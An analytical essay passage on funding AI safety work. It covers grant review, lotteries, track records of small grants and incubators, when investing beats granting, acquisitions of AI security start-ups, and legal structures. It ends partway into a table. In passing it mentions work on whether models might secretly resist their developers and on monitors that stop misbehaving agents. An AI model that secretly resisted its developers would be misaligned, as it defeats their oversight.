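A larger panel reduces the luck. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers have a correlation of

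k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, this is 0.56 for panels of five and 0.83 for panels of 20. But 20 reviewers are too expensive for a $50,000 grant, and even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that a panel is right.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether review scores predict good research, using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after they allowed for the scientist's record. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data for applications that had scored in roughly the top fifth, and found that scores barely predicted which of these grants would be productive. The two findings are compatible if reviewers can tell strong proposals from mediocre ones but can't rank the strong ones.

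Reviewers may also be biased against the proposals a hits-based funder most wants. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned medical research proposals to reviewers and found that the reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise.

All these studies concern established scientists, and those that measured success mostly counted papers and citations. AI safety reviewers may do worse, because they have less feedback from earlier grants and many applicants have no track record. Even venture capitalists, who learn which companies succeeded, could barely rank the ones they had chosen. It therefore seems reasonable for a funder to trust its reviewers to remove the weakest proposals, but not to tell the 20th best from the 40th.

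### Drawing lots

A lottery saves reviewers the time they would spend ranking proposals. They reject proposals that are weak or could do harm, and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for its Explorer grants since 2013. The British Academy began a trial of the method in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000.

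Suppose 100 proposals pass the first check and the funder can afford 20 grants of $50,000. Their true values have a standard deviation of $25,000 and follow a bell curve, and careful scores would have a correlation of 0.2 with those values. The top fifth by score would then be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average score, so choosing them instead of drawing lots would add

1.4 × 0.2 × $25,000 = $7,000

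per grant, or $140,000 in total. If careful scoring takes ten hours per proposal, it costs $100,000 at $100 an hour and $1.7m at $1,700 an hour. When grantmakers are scarce, the lottery is much better.

This result depends on the projects being similar in value. If the standard deviation of their values were $500,000, careful scoring would add $2.8m and be worth its cost even at $1,700 an hour. A bell curve fits heavy-tailed values poorly, but it still shows why lotteries are risky for a funder looking for hits, because even a slight ability to recognise a hit can be worth a lot. One compromise is to let each reviewer choose one favourite to be funded without entering the draw.

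If funders draw lots among the proposals that pass a quality bar, friendships and polished writing can't affect the final choice. They can still help a proposal pass the bar, and any prejudice that all the reviewers share will affect which proposals enter the draw. A known bar also encourages people to submit several barely adequate proposals, since each one is another chance of funding.

### Persuasive applicants and AI-written proposals

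A clear, well-argued proposal used to be reasonable evidence that the applicants had thought hard about their project. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and that before AI, 80% of good applicants and 20% of weak ones could write such a proposal. Then 80% of well-written proposals would have come from good applicants. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 70%, only 58% would. AI also makes it quick to apply to many funders, so reviewers have more proposals to read.

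Lightcone Commons gives every application a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The score may help reviewers notice mass-produced applications, but it is little help in judging the project itself, since a strong researcher who writes poor English may have good reasons to use AI and a persuasive fraud may not need it. The platform also gives evaluators AI tools for reading applications. If evaluators all rely on the same model, they will share its errors, and applicants can learn to write applications that it rates highly.

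Past work is harder to fake, and so is the opinion of a former colleague whom the funder finds without the applicant's help. A short conversation is also useful, because engineers who built a monitor themselves should be able to explain when it fails. Even if a grantmaker's time is worth $1,700 an hour, a half-hour call costs $850. At that rate, calls about $50,000 grants pay for themselves if one in every 58 prevents a worthless grant.

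## What has become of the small projects funded so far?

Grantmakers can't learn to choose better unless they find out how their earlier grants turned out. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to evaluate one fund's past grants, and was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done so.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018–2019

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed two rounds of grants, from November 2018 and April 2019, after every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He skipped five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and rated the other 23. He briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grant and contacted hardly anyone.

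| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30–40%, which he found disappointing but perhaps right for a fund that looks for hits. The figures in his table are a little higher. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. The share of successful grants could be as high as 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes went well. Those six were larger than the others, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000. When Sempere followed up with some of the grantees whose work he couldn't find online, he learned that they had done work but hadn't published it, or had put it somewhere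 obscure.

These ratings don't show whether any grant was a hit, because a grant can beat modest expectations and still be worth little more than it cost. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, got $39,000. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving other funders their share of the credit. But he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, which matters far more. A community centre in Moscow got $50,000, stayed open until 2020 and then supported itself online. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on what its organiser told him.

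One person made all these judgements and published only two of them in detail, so nobody can check how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The sample is also small, so even if every rating is right, six unexpected successes in 23 grants are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. The more useful finding may be that grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better than the rest.

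It is also unclear how far these results apply to later grants. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund unexpectedly received about $715,000 after the first month of applications, so it reopened applications for two weeks and then granted $875,150. A fund whose budget suddenly grows that much may accept weaker projects than usual.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. The fund's last narrative grant report covers the period up to March 2024, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explains that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, so a new team shouldn't inherit its name. That is also a good reason not to apply the old fund's success rate to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can evaluated the old fund in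 2023 and decided to rely on it, but hasn't evaluated the new one, according to its page *Effective Altruism Funds*. The new fund describes its money as "tolerant of failure" and plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

### Manifund's list of successes

Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1m. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) picks out six early successes, partly from a ranking by Claude. They include $2,500 for Neuronpedia, whose tools for studying the inside of AI models are now used at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and $190,000 for a set of questions about dangerous knowledge that is now a standard test in one area of research. A third, ChinaTalk, was a part-time newsletter and podcast when regrantors gave it about $38,000, and now has five full-time staff.

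Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of a hits-based programme. This is correct if those successes are worth more than the whole programme cost, but the list doesn't show that they are. The six entries received about $740,000, or 15% of the money, and the list gives no information about the other 85%. It also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Manifund chose how many projects to name. Six out of 201 is 3%, close to the 4% in venture capital, but naming ten would have made it 5%.

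An earlier review by a Manifund employee, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson 2025), is more balanced. It discusses three grants he liked and three he thought were poor choices for regranting. The second three were mostly large grants to organisations that already had other funders. None was a failure, and Manifund's founder added that some of the recipients deserved much more money.

Richardson did worry that one of the three might do harm. The regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner had given Epoch AI $200,000 towards a confidential new test of advanced AI, and AI developers could, Richardson feared, use such tests to train more capable models. A reviewer who checked only whether Epoch had built the test would count the grant as a success.

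People can also disagree about whether a grant was good even when its result is fully public. Gavin Leech got $9,000 from two regrantors, and more from others, to update his survey of AI safety research. The new edition was about as thorough as the previous one but got half as many votes on the forum LessWrong. Richardson would still have approved the grant if he had known this. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure it was a particularly good grant.

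### Did the first $143,000 make Timaeus?

The research group Timaeus is the best-documented case of an AI safety project that started small. It began as a six-month study of how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave it about $143,000. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had already mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added about $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2m and $1.5m in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus joined Resolution, which has $160m.

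Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what an early investor would have earned if Timaeus had been a company. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32m, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that 53-fold return, the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6m, more than Manifund's regrantors have given away in total.

The calculation assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year but ignores dilution. If that share was 20%, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the early stake roughly in half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the return would be 27-fold. It would fall to 18-fold if the calculation included only the $108m of Resolution's grant that doesn't depend on hiring and computing needs.

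A bigger problem is that a grant is a cost. Coefficient could have spent the $32m on something else, so the benefit is only whatever extra good the money does at Resolution. Timaeus might also have existed without Manifund. Richardson thinks it would probably have received its later funding anyway, but would have started several months later. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would never have started, and that its share of Resolution does 20% more good than Coefficient's next-best use of the money. Then the expected gain from the first grant is

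0.1 × 0.2 × $32m = $640,000

This is about 4.5 times what the regrantors paid, not counting the months saved or the research Timaeus did on its own. If both guesses are double the true values, the gain is $160,000, barely more than the $143,000 grant. The early funding may well have been an excellent use of money, but that conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody knows.

Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's support helped Timaeus win later grants, because other funders could see who was backing it and why. Founders have reason to speak well of their first funder, but a small grant could plausibly help a project in this way.

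Manifund also claims that the first donation to MATS, the training programme for researchers, was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. That may be true, but donors at the time had to choose among beginners, most of them now forgotten, without knowing which would succeed. The fair comparison is between the average first grant to a beginner and a grant to MATS now.

Two other cases on Manifund's list show how much the importance of early grants can vary. In 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious, instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m and has assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models at the company's request. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", and without it he might have taken a job doing something else. Apollo Research,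 by contrast, had already raised about $2m from larger funders when regrantors gave it $335,000, and it would almost certainly have existed without their money.

### Incubators and accelerators

Incubators help people start organisations, and accelerators help young companies grow. Both like to report how much their graduates have raised.

Seldon Labs runs a San Francisco accelerator for AI security companies. It says the teams in its first batch (including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs) raised more than $10m in total and signed contracts with AI developers including Anthropic and xAI. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened without Seldon, co-founder Esben Kran answered that the programme was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment. He also credited it with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round and with blocking an investor who might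 later have wrecked a company's mission. If Seldon can clearly claim only the $565,000, that is less than 6% of the money the teams raised.

Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organisations from its London pilot in the winter of 2024/25. Most were, or expected to be, nonprofits. The three that Catalyze Impact later highlighted raised very different amounts from the programme's circle of donors. Luthien, which builds tools to keep untrusted AI systems under control, received nearly $190,000 of the $500,000 it wanted. Coordinal Research, which automates safety research, received $110,000. Wiser Human, which tests safeguards, received $15,000 of the $400,000 it had hoped for.

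Coordinal also shows why survival is hard to count. Its two founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, appear in Catalyze's list of 11 as heads of two separate organisations. Someone checking that list today might record two closures, although the founders had started Coordinal together, perhaps because the programme introduced them.

Catalyze's proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, set a much harder target, which was for at least 30% of the organisations to raise over $1m each within a year. With 11 organisations, that means four. The three that Catalyze highlighted had raised far less than $1m, though they were only a few months old when it reported on them. Participants thought the programme had saved them about 11 months on average. That is encouraging, but people who have just finished an intensive course and made friends there are not the best judges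 of what they would have done without it.

Other programmes report larger totals that are no easier to interpret. Halcyon Futures reports 30 new organisations and $500m in follow-on funding, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That averages nearly $17m per organisation, but one or two successful companies could account for most of the money. The training organisation BlueDot Impact reports 50 participants in its week-long incubators and more than $10m raised.

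Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, ran a programme outside AI safety that helped launch 24 start-ups whose founders promised to give charity half of any proceeds from selling them. Baas reported, in a discussion of Baas and T.K. (2026), *AIM’s Founding to Give Program*, that the median founder estimated a 65–75% chance of starting something within three years even without the programme. If AI safety founders are similar, incubators mostly speed up the founding of organisations that would have existed anyway. Ambitious Impact stopped the programme in June 2026 because the most promising versions would have taken it too far from its main work with nonprofits.

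### What charity incubation can tell us

That main work is Charity Entrepreneurship, which has a longer record of creating organisations. It researches charity ideas, recruits founders, matches them with each other and trains them for two months. The best proposals then get $50,000–$200,000. Charity Entrepreneurship's own *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) estimates that 40% of its charities become at least as cost-effective as the strongest in their fields, another 40% do some good but less, or less clearly, and 20% have closed or might close. Giving What We Can's *AIM* puts the total at more than 50 charities by 2025, with over $68m raised.

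These figures are also an organisation's estimates of its own success, and the middle group includes every charity in its first year. They are still more informative than similar figures would be in AI safety, because a charity that treats depression can measure patients' symptoms before and after treatment and divide the improvement by the cost. Evaluators such as GiveWell have already done this for other charities, so there is a standard to meet.

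Charity Entrepreneurship also has an easier task, because it can often take a treatment that has worked in one country and offer it in another, where each new patient adds to the benefit. An AI safety group may be testing an untried idea to prevent an event that may never happen. I therefore don't expect 40% of AI safety start-ups to match the best in their field, and it is hard to say what matching them would mean.

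### How much money went to how many projects?

Estimating a hit rate requires a list of everything that funders backed. *Announcing Trace* describes one built by Manifund, a free database of more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003, worth $2.8 billion. The average grant is about $620,000, but the database includes rough estimates for funders that don't publish their grants. For one of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million. A chart of all the grants could therefore show bundles of small grants as a few enormous ones.

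Manifund's data on its own grants is cleaner. This table uses the rounded amounts from Manifund's *Where regrantors give* for the 146 grants in its 2025 cycle.

| Size of grant | Number | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 82 | 56% | 13% |
| $10,000 to under $50,000 | 54 | 37% | 44% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | 7% | 43% |

The median grant was about $6,500. Ten projects received about 61% of the money, which is more concentrated than the table suggests because several regrantors can support the same project. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. The regrantors chose these amounts, so they don't measure how unequal the projects' results will be.

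### Why published results look too good

Successful projects are easier to find online because they have websites, staff and funders who like to mention them. Suppose 100 grants lead to five hits, 30 modest results and 65 failures, and someone searching online finds all the hits, 24 of the modest results and 20 of the failures. The hit rate among the projects they find is 5 in 49, or about 10%, twice the true rate of 5%.

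Sempere kept most of his reviews private because a bad one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might be wrong. This was considerate, and other reviewers probably feel the same, but it further skews what the public hears towards successes.

A list of surviving projects would not show which ones had nearly run out of money. In 2025 Apart Research appealed for urgent help because its funding would end that June. It raised $135,000 through Manifund, most of it from regrantors, and the following year it received the $200,000 grant from Founders Pledge.

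Funders sometimes publish their own failures. In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund admits that its small trials of these markets didn't work out. In an impact market, a donor who funds a project early can later sell the credit for it to someone who thinks it did a lot of good. The sale price would give the donor an outside buyer's valuation of the project to use instead of their own opinion. Manifund still believes in the idea but found that the complications weren't worth it at a small scale. Even in a working market, prices would only reflect what buyers thought a project had achieved.

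When hits are rare, small grading errors can greatly inflate the reported hit rate. If 4% of projects are hits and a reviewer recognises all of them, but also mistakes 5% of the others for hits, the reviewer will report a hit rate of nearly 9%, and more than half of the reported hits will be false. Funders who grade their own grants could easily make this many mistakes in their favour.

### What would it take to measure the hit rate?

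If the true rate is 4%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 370 independent projects. Manifund's 201 projects aren't enough, and most other funders have fewer of this kind, so several funders would have to pool their records. They would need even more projects if some tend to succeed or fail together.

Reviewers should draw a random sample from a list of first grants, fixed before anyone looks at the results. For each project, they would need the original forecast and a definition of a hit. They should check on it at set intervals, perhaps after one, three and five years, and contact people who have left as well as those who stayed. Two reviewers with no stake in the grants could separately rate each project for harm as well as benefit. It would help to record whether an AI developer used the work or a government acted on it, since money raised shows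 only what other funders believed. To spare people embarrassment, the reviewers could publish the totals and keep the individual ratings private.

Reviewing 370 projects at ten hours each would take two people about a year. At $100 an hour, it would cost $370,000, or about 0.02% of the field's expected funding for 2026. Difficult cases may need more than ten hours, but even ten times that budget would be small, at about 0.2% of the funding.

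The reviewers would also have to estimate what would have happened without each grant. The best way is to compare funded projects with similar ones that narrowly missed out, as in Howell's study of energy companies. The first round of grantmaking.ai may make this possible. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications but funded only 33, leaving at least 58 endorsed projects that the round didn't fund. The 33 funded projects have to post quarterly progress reports, and somebody could ask the other 58 the same questions.

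Some of the 58 unfunded teams will find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less important than they were. At a 4% hit rate, the 33 funded projects should produce only one or two hits, far too few to measure the rate. But within a year or two, the comparison could show how many of the unfunded teams went ahead anyway.

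## What is given up when AI safety money must earn a return?

An investor has to back a company that somebody will pay, which rules out a lot of useful safety work. But unlike a grantmaker, an investor might get its money back and could then spend it on AI safety again.

Suppose the three engineers sell their sabotage monitor to 100 companies and it saves each of them $200,000 a year. They can charge up to $20m a year in total. Suppose instead that they discover a way to train models that lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the discovery is worth $100m. That is only about one cent for each person on Earth, so no customer gains enough to pay for it.

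### What customers will buy

Companies pay for safety work when a failure would cost them money. They hire security testers to attack an AI system before criminals do, and they buy tools that monitor AI agents and can stop them. Assurance firms check a system on behalf of people who can't check it themselves, such as insurers.

Most of this demand is for cybersecurity. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, spoke to founders during the public argument about rogue AI that September and found that they were focused on security. One company already uses AI models in place of some of its expensive outside security consultants. OpenAI and Anthropic are also building cyber-defence businesses, so a security start-up may have to compete with the developers whose models it tests. One founder said that many of the weaknesses these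 tools find are in old software, so demand could fall once companies have fixed them.

It is much harder to sell a theory of why a training method is safe, or advice that a government doesn't want to hear. Coefficient Giving wants AI to have institutions like those that investigate plane crashes and insure bank deposits, but few customers would pay to set them up. Customers will pay for assurance, but a company that needs a certificate may prefer the examiner who is easiest to satisfy.

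### AE Studio's case for start-ups

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that the field needed many more start-ups. It said investors could supply money that alignment research wasn't getting from donors, and a successful company would leave behind a team that had worked together and some staff rich enough to fund other people's projects.

AE Studio also thought that customers would provide useful feedback. Someone trying to solve the whole alignment problem may not be able to tell whether they are making progress, but a company working on one small part of it can at least see whether anyone buys the result. AE Studio hoped that many partial solutions would add up, and expected that people would eventually want reliable, well-aligned systems most. It also argued that investors hoping for large rewards would pay for speculative experiments that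 existing organisations were too hesitant to try, though it expected most of the companies to fail and a few to matter enormously.

The consultancy had an interest in this. It offered consulting to would-be founders and had access to investment opportunities in the area, and one co-author held a stake in OpenAI.

Customers give feedback only on what they notice, which weakens the feedback argument. They will complain often about the monitor's false alarms but may never see a real attempt at sabotage. Engineers who listen to them will cut the false alarms, perhaps by making the monitor less sensitive. AE Studio conceded a related problem, that a product might work on today's models and fail on stronger ones, but replied that people could detect such a failure and use it as evidence of danger. That's true, but the company would have to look for failures in its own product and then publish them.

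Another objection is that these companies might make AI more capable or increase demand for it. AE Studio answered that far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment, so a few safety start-ups would make almost no difference. One co-author guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% and probably halves progress on safety, but admitted that these effects are hard to estimate. AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The survey shows that most of these researchers accept the risk, but it doesn't measure the risk. A start-up's contribution to safety is also tiny next to the whole problem, so its effect on capabilities should be compared with its effect on safety, not with the whole industry's effect.

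Investors can also push a company to change its purpose. One commenter on AE Studio's essay had seen several start-ups fail because the founders' personal goals, a vague business plan and their duties to investors didn't fit together. Another, who worked for an AI start-up, expected that most alignment companies would make their money by selling themselves to a large AI developer desperate for alignment staff and methods. This would give them a reason to keep discoveries secret until the sale. Esben Kran wrote on Manifund that Seldon Labs had blocked an investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission two years later. Kran was guessing at the value of his own work, but Seldon takes the danger seriously enough that it also helps its companies write a public purpose into their charters.

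### When does an investment beat a grant?

A simple rule helps. Count the safety value of a granted dollar as 1. An invested dollar is then worth

k + δm

Here k is the safety value the investment adds, m is the number of dollars it is expected to return, and δ is the value of a dollar received later compared with a dollar now.

Suppose k is 0.3 and δ is 0.5. An investment that returns 80 cents on the dollar is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is less than the grant's value of 1. One that returns $1.50 on the dollar is worth 1.05, slightly more than the grant. The two are equal when the return per dollar is m = (1 − k) / δ, which here is $1.40.

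The value of k depends on whether other investors would have supplied the money. If a company does 0.6 units of safety work per dollar, and there is an even chance that someone else would have funded it, k is 0.3. If the chance is 90%, k is 0.06, and the investment has to return about $1.90 to match a grant. A funder faces a similar problem when a company asks for a grant. Foresight Institute lets companies apply for its *Secure AI Grant* but expects them to explain why they need grant money.

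This makes it hard to find an investment that is good on both counts. A company that looks likely to make a lot of money will attract other investors, so k will be low. If nobody else wants to invest, k may be high, but m is probably low. The exceptions are companies that ordinary investors have misjudged, and a funder needs some reason to think it has found one.

Short timelines reduce δ. Suppose a start-up will take eight years to pay its investors, and a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI will have made the money useless by then. If the money would otherwise be half as useful as it is today, δ is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the investment has to return $3.50 to match a grant. δ also falls if the funder expects large new donations in the meantime.

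| Case | k | δ | Value at m = 1.5 | Return needed to match a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Others would probably have invested | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Short timelines | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Product also speeds up dangerous AI | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.4 |

The investment's narrow win in the first row is also less secure than it looks. AI start-ups tend to pay off when other AI investments do, which is when safety funders who own AI shares are already rich. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, the investment returns $3 and a later dollar is worth 0.3; in a slump, it returns nothing and a later dollar is worth 0.7. The averages are still m = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, but all the money arrives when it is least useful, so the return is worth 0.5 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.45 instead of 0.75. The investment's total falls to 0.75, well below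 the grant's.

Only money that goes back into safety should count towards m. A foundation may reinvest all its returns this way, whereas a private investor might spend the profit on something else.

### What impact funds have earned

A funder's third option is to buy ordinary investments and give the proceeds away later. If those investments return M dollars and do nothing for safety, they are worth δM. A safety investment with a lower return m is better only if k is greater than δ(M − m). So it matters how much return investors give up when they also want to do good, which is called concessionary investment.

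The best evidence comes from venture funds with other social aims. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, studied 4,659 funds, including 159 impact funds, which openly pursued a social goal as well as a profit. Their goals included cutting greenhouse gases, reducing poverty and developing local businesses. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds of the same industry, region and starting year.

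Over ten years, a dollar grows to $3.11 in an ordinary investment returning 12% a year, but to $2.02 in an impact investment returning 7.3%. With δ at 0.3, the missing $1.08 is worth about a third of a granted dollar. An impact investment therefore has to do at least that much good directly to beat an ordinary one, though neither would necessarily beat a grant.

The investors may have knowingly accepted low returns, or they may just have been disappointed. To find out which, Barber and colleagues looked at about 24,000 investments by some 3,500 investors between 1995 and 2014. They used what was known when each fund was raising money to estimate the return an investor could have expected. They then compared how much a higher expected return and a social goal each raised the chance that an investor would choose a fund. On average, investors behaved as if they were willing to give up 2.5 to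 3.7 percentage points of return a year for the social goal.

Foundations and development organisations as a group gave up 3.4 to 6.2 points of return, though the result for foundations alone was small and didn't appear in every version of the analysis. Investors with a legal duty to seek financial returns gave up less. Investors gave up the most for funds that worked on the environment, on poverty, or for women and minorities. They did not clearly give up returns for funds that worked on small businesses, health or education. Barber and colleagues call this comparison between types of fund preliminary because the groups were small. They suggest that investors sacrifice more for something they regard as a public good than for something that could support itself financially.

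If so, investors may expect a full return from AI security companies and be generous only with work that can't earn one anyway. The 4.7-point figure comes from funds that were not AI safety funds and whose record ends in 2014. It suggests that a social aim can lower returns, but it is a poor forecast of what any particular AI safety fund will earn.

### What specialist funds look for

The specialist AI safety funds mostly back products. Geoff Ralston, who runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, says in *Accelerating Safely* that it will consider anything related to AI safety or security. He meets founders every week to help them work out what customers want and raise their next round. According to its notice, the fund also introduces them to leading venture capitalists, so a company that does well will soon have investors who may care much less about safety.

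Juniper Ventures invests only in AI assurance, which it defines broadly. Besides Apollo Research, its second fund's first investments were Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for people with sensitive data. The certification company DNV backed the fund as part of a plan to invest in AI assurance, so DNV has commercial reasons to want this market to grow.

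All these companies could make AI safer, but in different ways. Apollo's work bears directly on whether a model might secretly resist its developers. A private AI system protects its users' data, which is valuable but doesn't obviously make a catastrophe less likely. "AI assurance" covers both, so a funder using the rule above would need to estimate k separately for each company.

The value of k is probably highest for the first $100,000, when a company has only an idea and few other investors will consider it. The value falls quickly once big venture firms compete to invest.

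### What happened when larger firms bought them

Larger companies buy many AI security start-ups. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes such purchases as a theme of the year. The best-documented case is Promptfoo, which Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded in July 2024 and which makes free, open-source tools that test AI models and agents for weaknesses. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company. By then Promptfoo had over 20 employees and had raised $23m, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used Promptfoo's tools.

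OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the price of the deal, so the investors' return is not publicly known. *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that Promptfoo was valued at about $85.5m in its 2025 funding round, when investors put in $18.4m. If OpenAI paid that valuation, those investors only got their money back. For a tenfold return, OpenAI would have had to pay around $855m. Earlier investors, who put in $4.6m, probably did better, since companies are usually valued lower when they are younger.

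The effect on safety is also uncertain. OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo's tools free and open, and planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. More agents may therefore be tested before they are deployed. But people also used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI now owns it. Even if OpenAI never interferes, a funder who backed Promptfoo as an independent check on AI developers would have lost that independence within two years, though they might have profited from the sale.

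Other buyers were not AI developers. *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports that Anaconda, which supplies software to programmers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to its platform. In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy two start-ups, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. CrowdStrike wants to watch what AI agents do, test them before companies use them, and shut them down if they misbehave, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026). The three engineers want to build tools that do similar things. CrowdStrike can sell such tools to far more customers than a start-up could, and it doesn't have a model of its own to protect.

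These sales show that ordinary companies will pay for monitoring and testing tools. That weakens the case for spending charitable money on them, because private investors can see the same market. A funder can still do a lot of good if it finds a useful tool that is too early or too strange for those investors.

### What can a legal form enforce?

A funder worried about a later change of purpose has several ways to try to prevent it, and they protect different things.

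A programme-related investment (PRI) is a loan or share purchase that a US private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose. The foundation may make a profit, but that can't be a significant purpose of the investment. One relevant test is whether investors who care only about profit would have invested on the same terms, which is close to asking whether k is above zero. The foundation faces tax penalties if it breaks the PRI rules. Those rules don't bind the company, so the foundation has to write conditions into the contract, such as a right to its money back if the company abandons the charitable work.

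Some American states offer a form of company, the L3C, whose founding documents contain the main PRI conditions. Its promoters hoped that any investment in an L3C would automatically count as a PRI, but the tax authority has never issued guidance confirming this, according to Impact Terms' *Low Profit Limited Liability Companies (L3Cs)*. An L3C also can't pursue political or legislative aims, so it wouldn't suit a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

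The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' interests. Impact Terms' *Benefit Corporations* warns that people often confuse this legal status with the "B Corp" certificate, which is issued by a private organisation and does not confer the status. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) quotes critics who call the PBC unworkable or a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking.

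The critics have a point about enforcement. In Delaware, where most large American start-ups register, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests, so a grantmaker with no shares can't. The shareholders who sue usually need at least 2% of the shares between them, and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund would get about 1% at the cap. By default, the directors and a simple majority of the shareholder votes can turn a PBC back into an ordinary company. PBC status therefore does much more to protect directors who want to put safety before profit than to make other directors do so.

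Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't seem to deter investors. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, found that Delaware PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Investment in PBCs rises when venture firms raise funds with a social aim and falls after states restrict such aims, so some investors apparently care about the social aim. But founders who expect to raise venture capital may be more likely to choose the form, so becoming a PBC wouldn't necessarily double a company's chances.

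Founders can also keep voting control. According to Transform Finance's *Governance is a Design Problem* (2026), when the shoe company Allbirds went public as a PBC in 2021, its co-founders' shares carried ten times the usual votes. This protects the company's purpose as long as the founders keep their shares and still believe in that purpose.

A cap on returns limits how much investors gain from taking extreme risks. OpenAI's first outside investors, for example, could originally make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to its nonprofit. But a cap that high doesn't affect an investor whose shares have risen fivefold, who still has the usual reasons to want more. The people who agreed to a cap can also later agree to remove it. OpenAI's caps ended when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a conversion that Variant's *AI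 Governance* discusses.

Finally, a charity can own shares, which bring it only money unless they carry votes that let it help choose the directors. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, can appoint OpenAI's directors. Anthropic gave a similar power to a trust whose special shares can elect a majority of the board, although critics doubt that the trustees have used it much. Ownership by a charity is also much firmer than a promise to give. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing describes its co-founders' pledges to give away most of their shares as revocable and not legally binding.

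| Form | What it protects | Who can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
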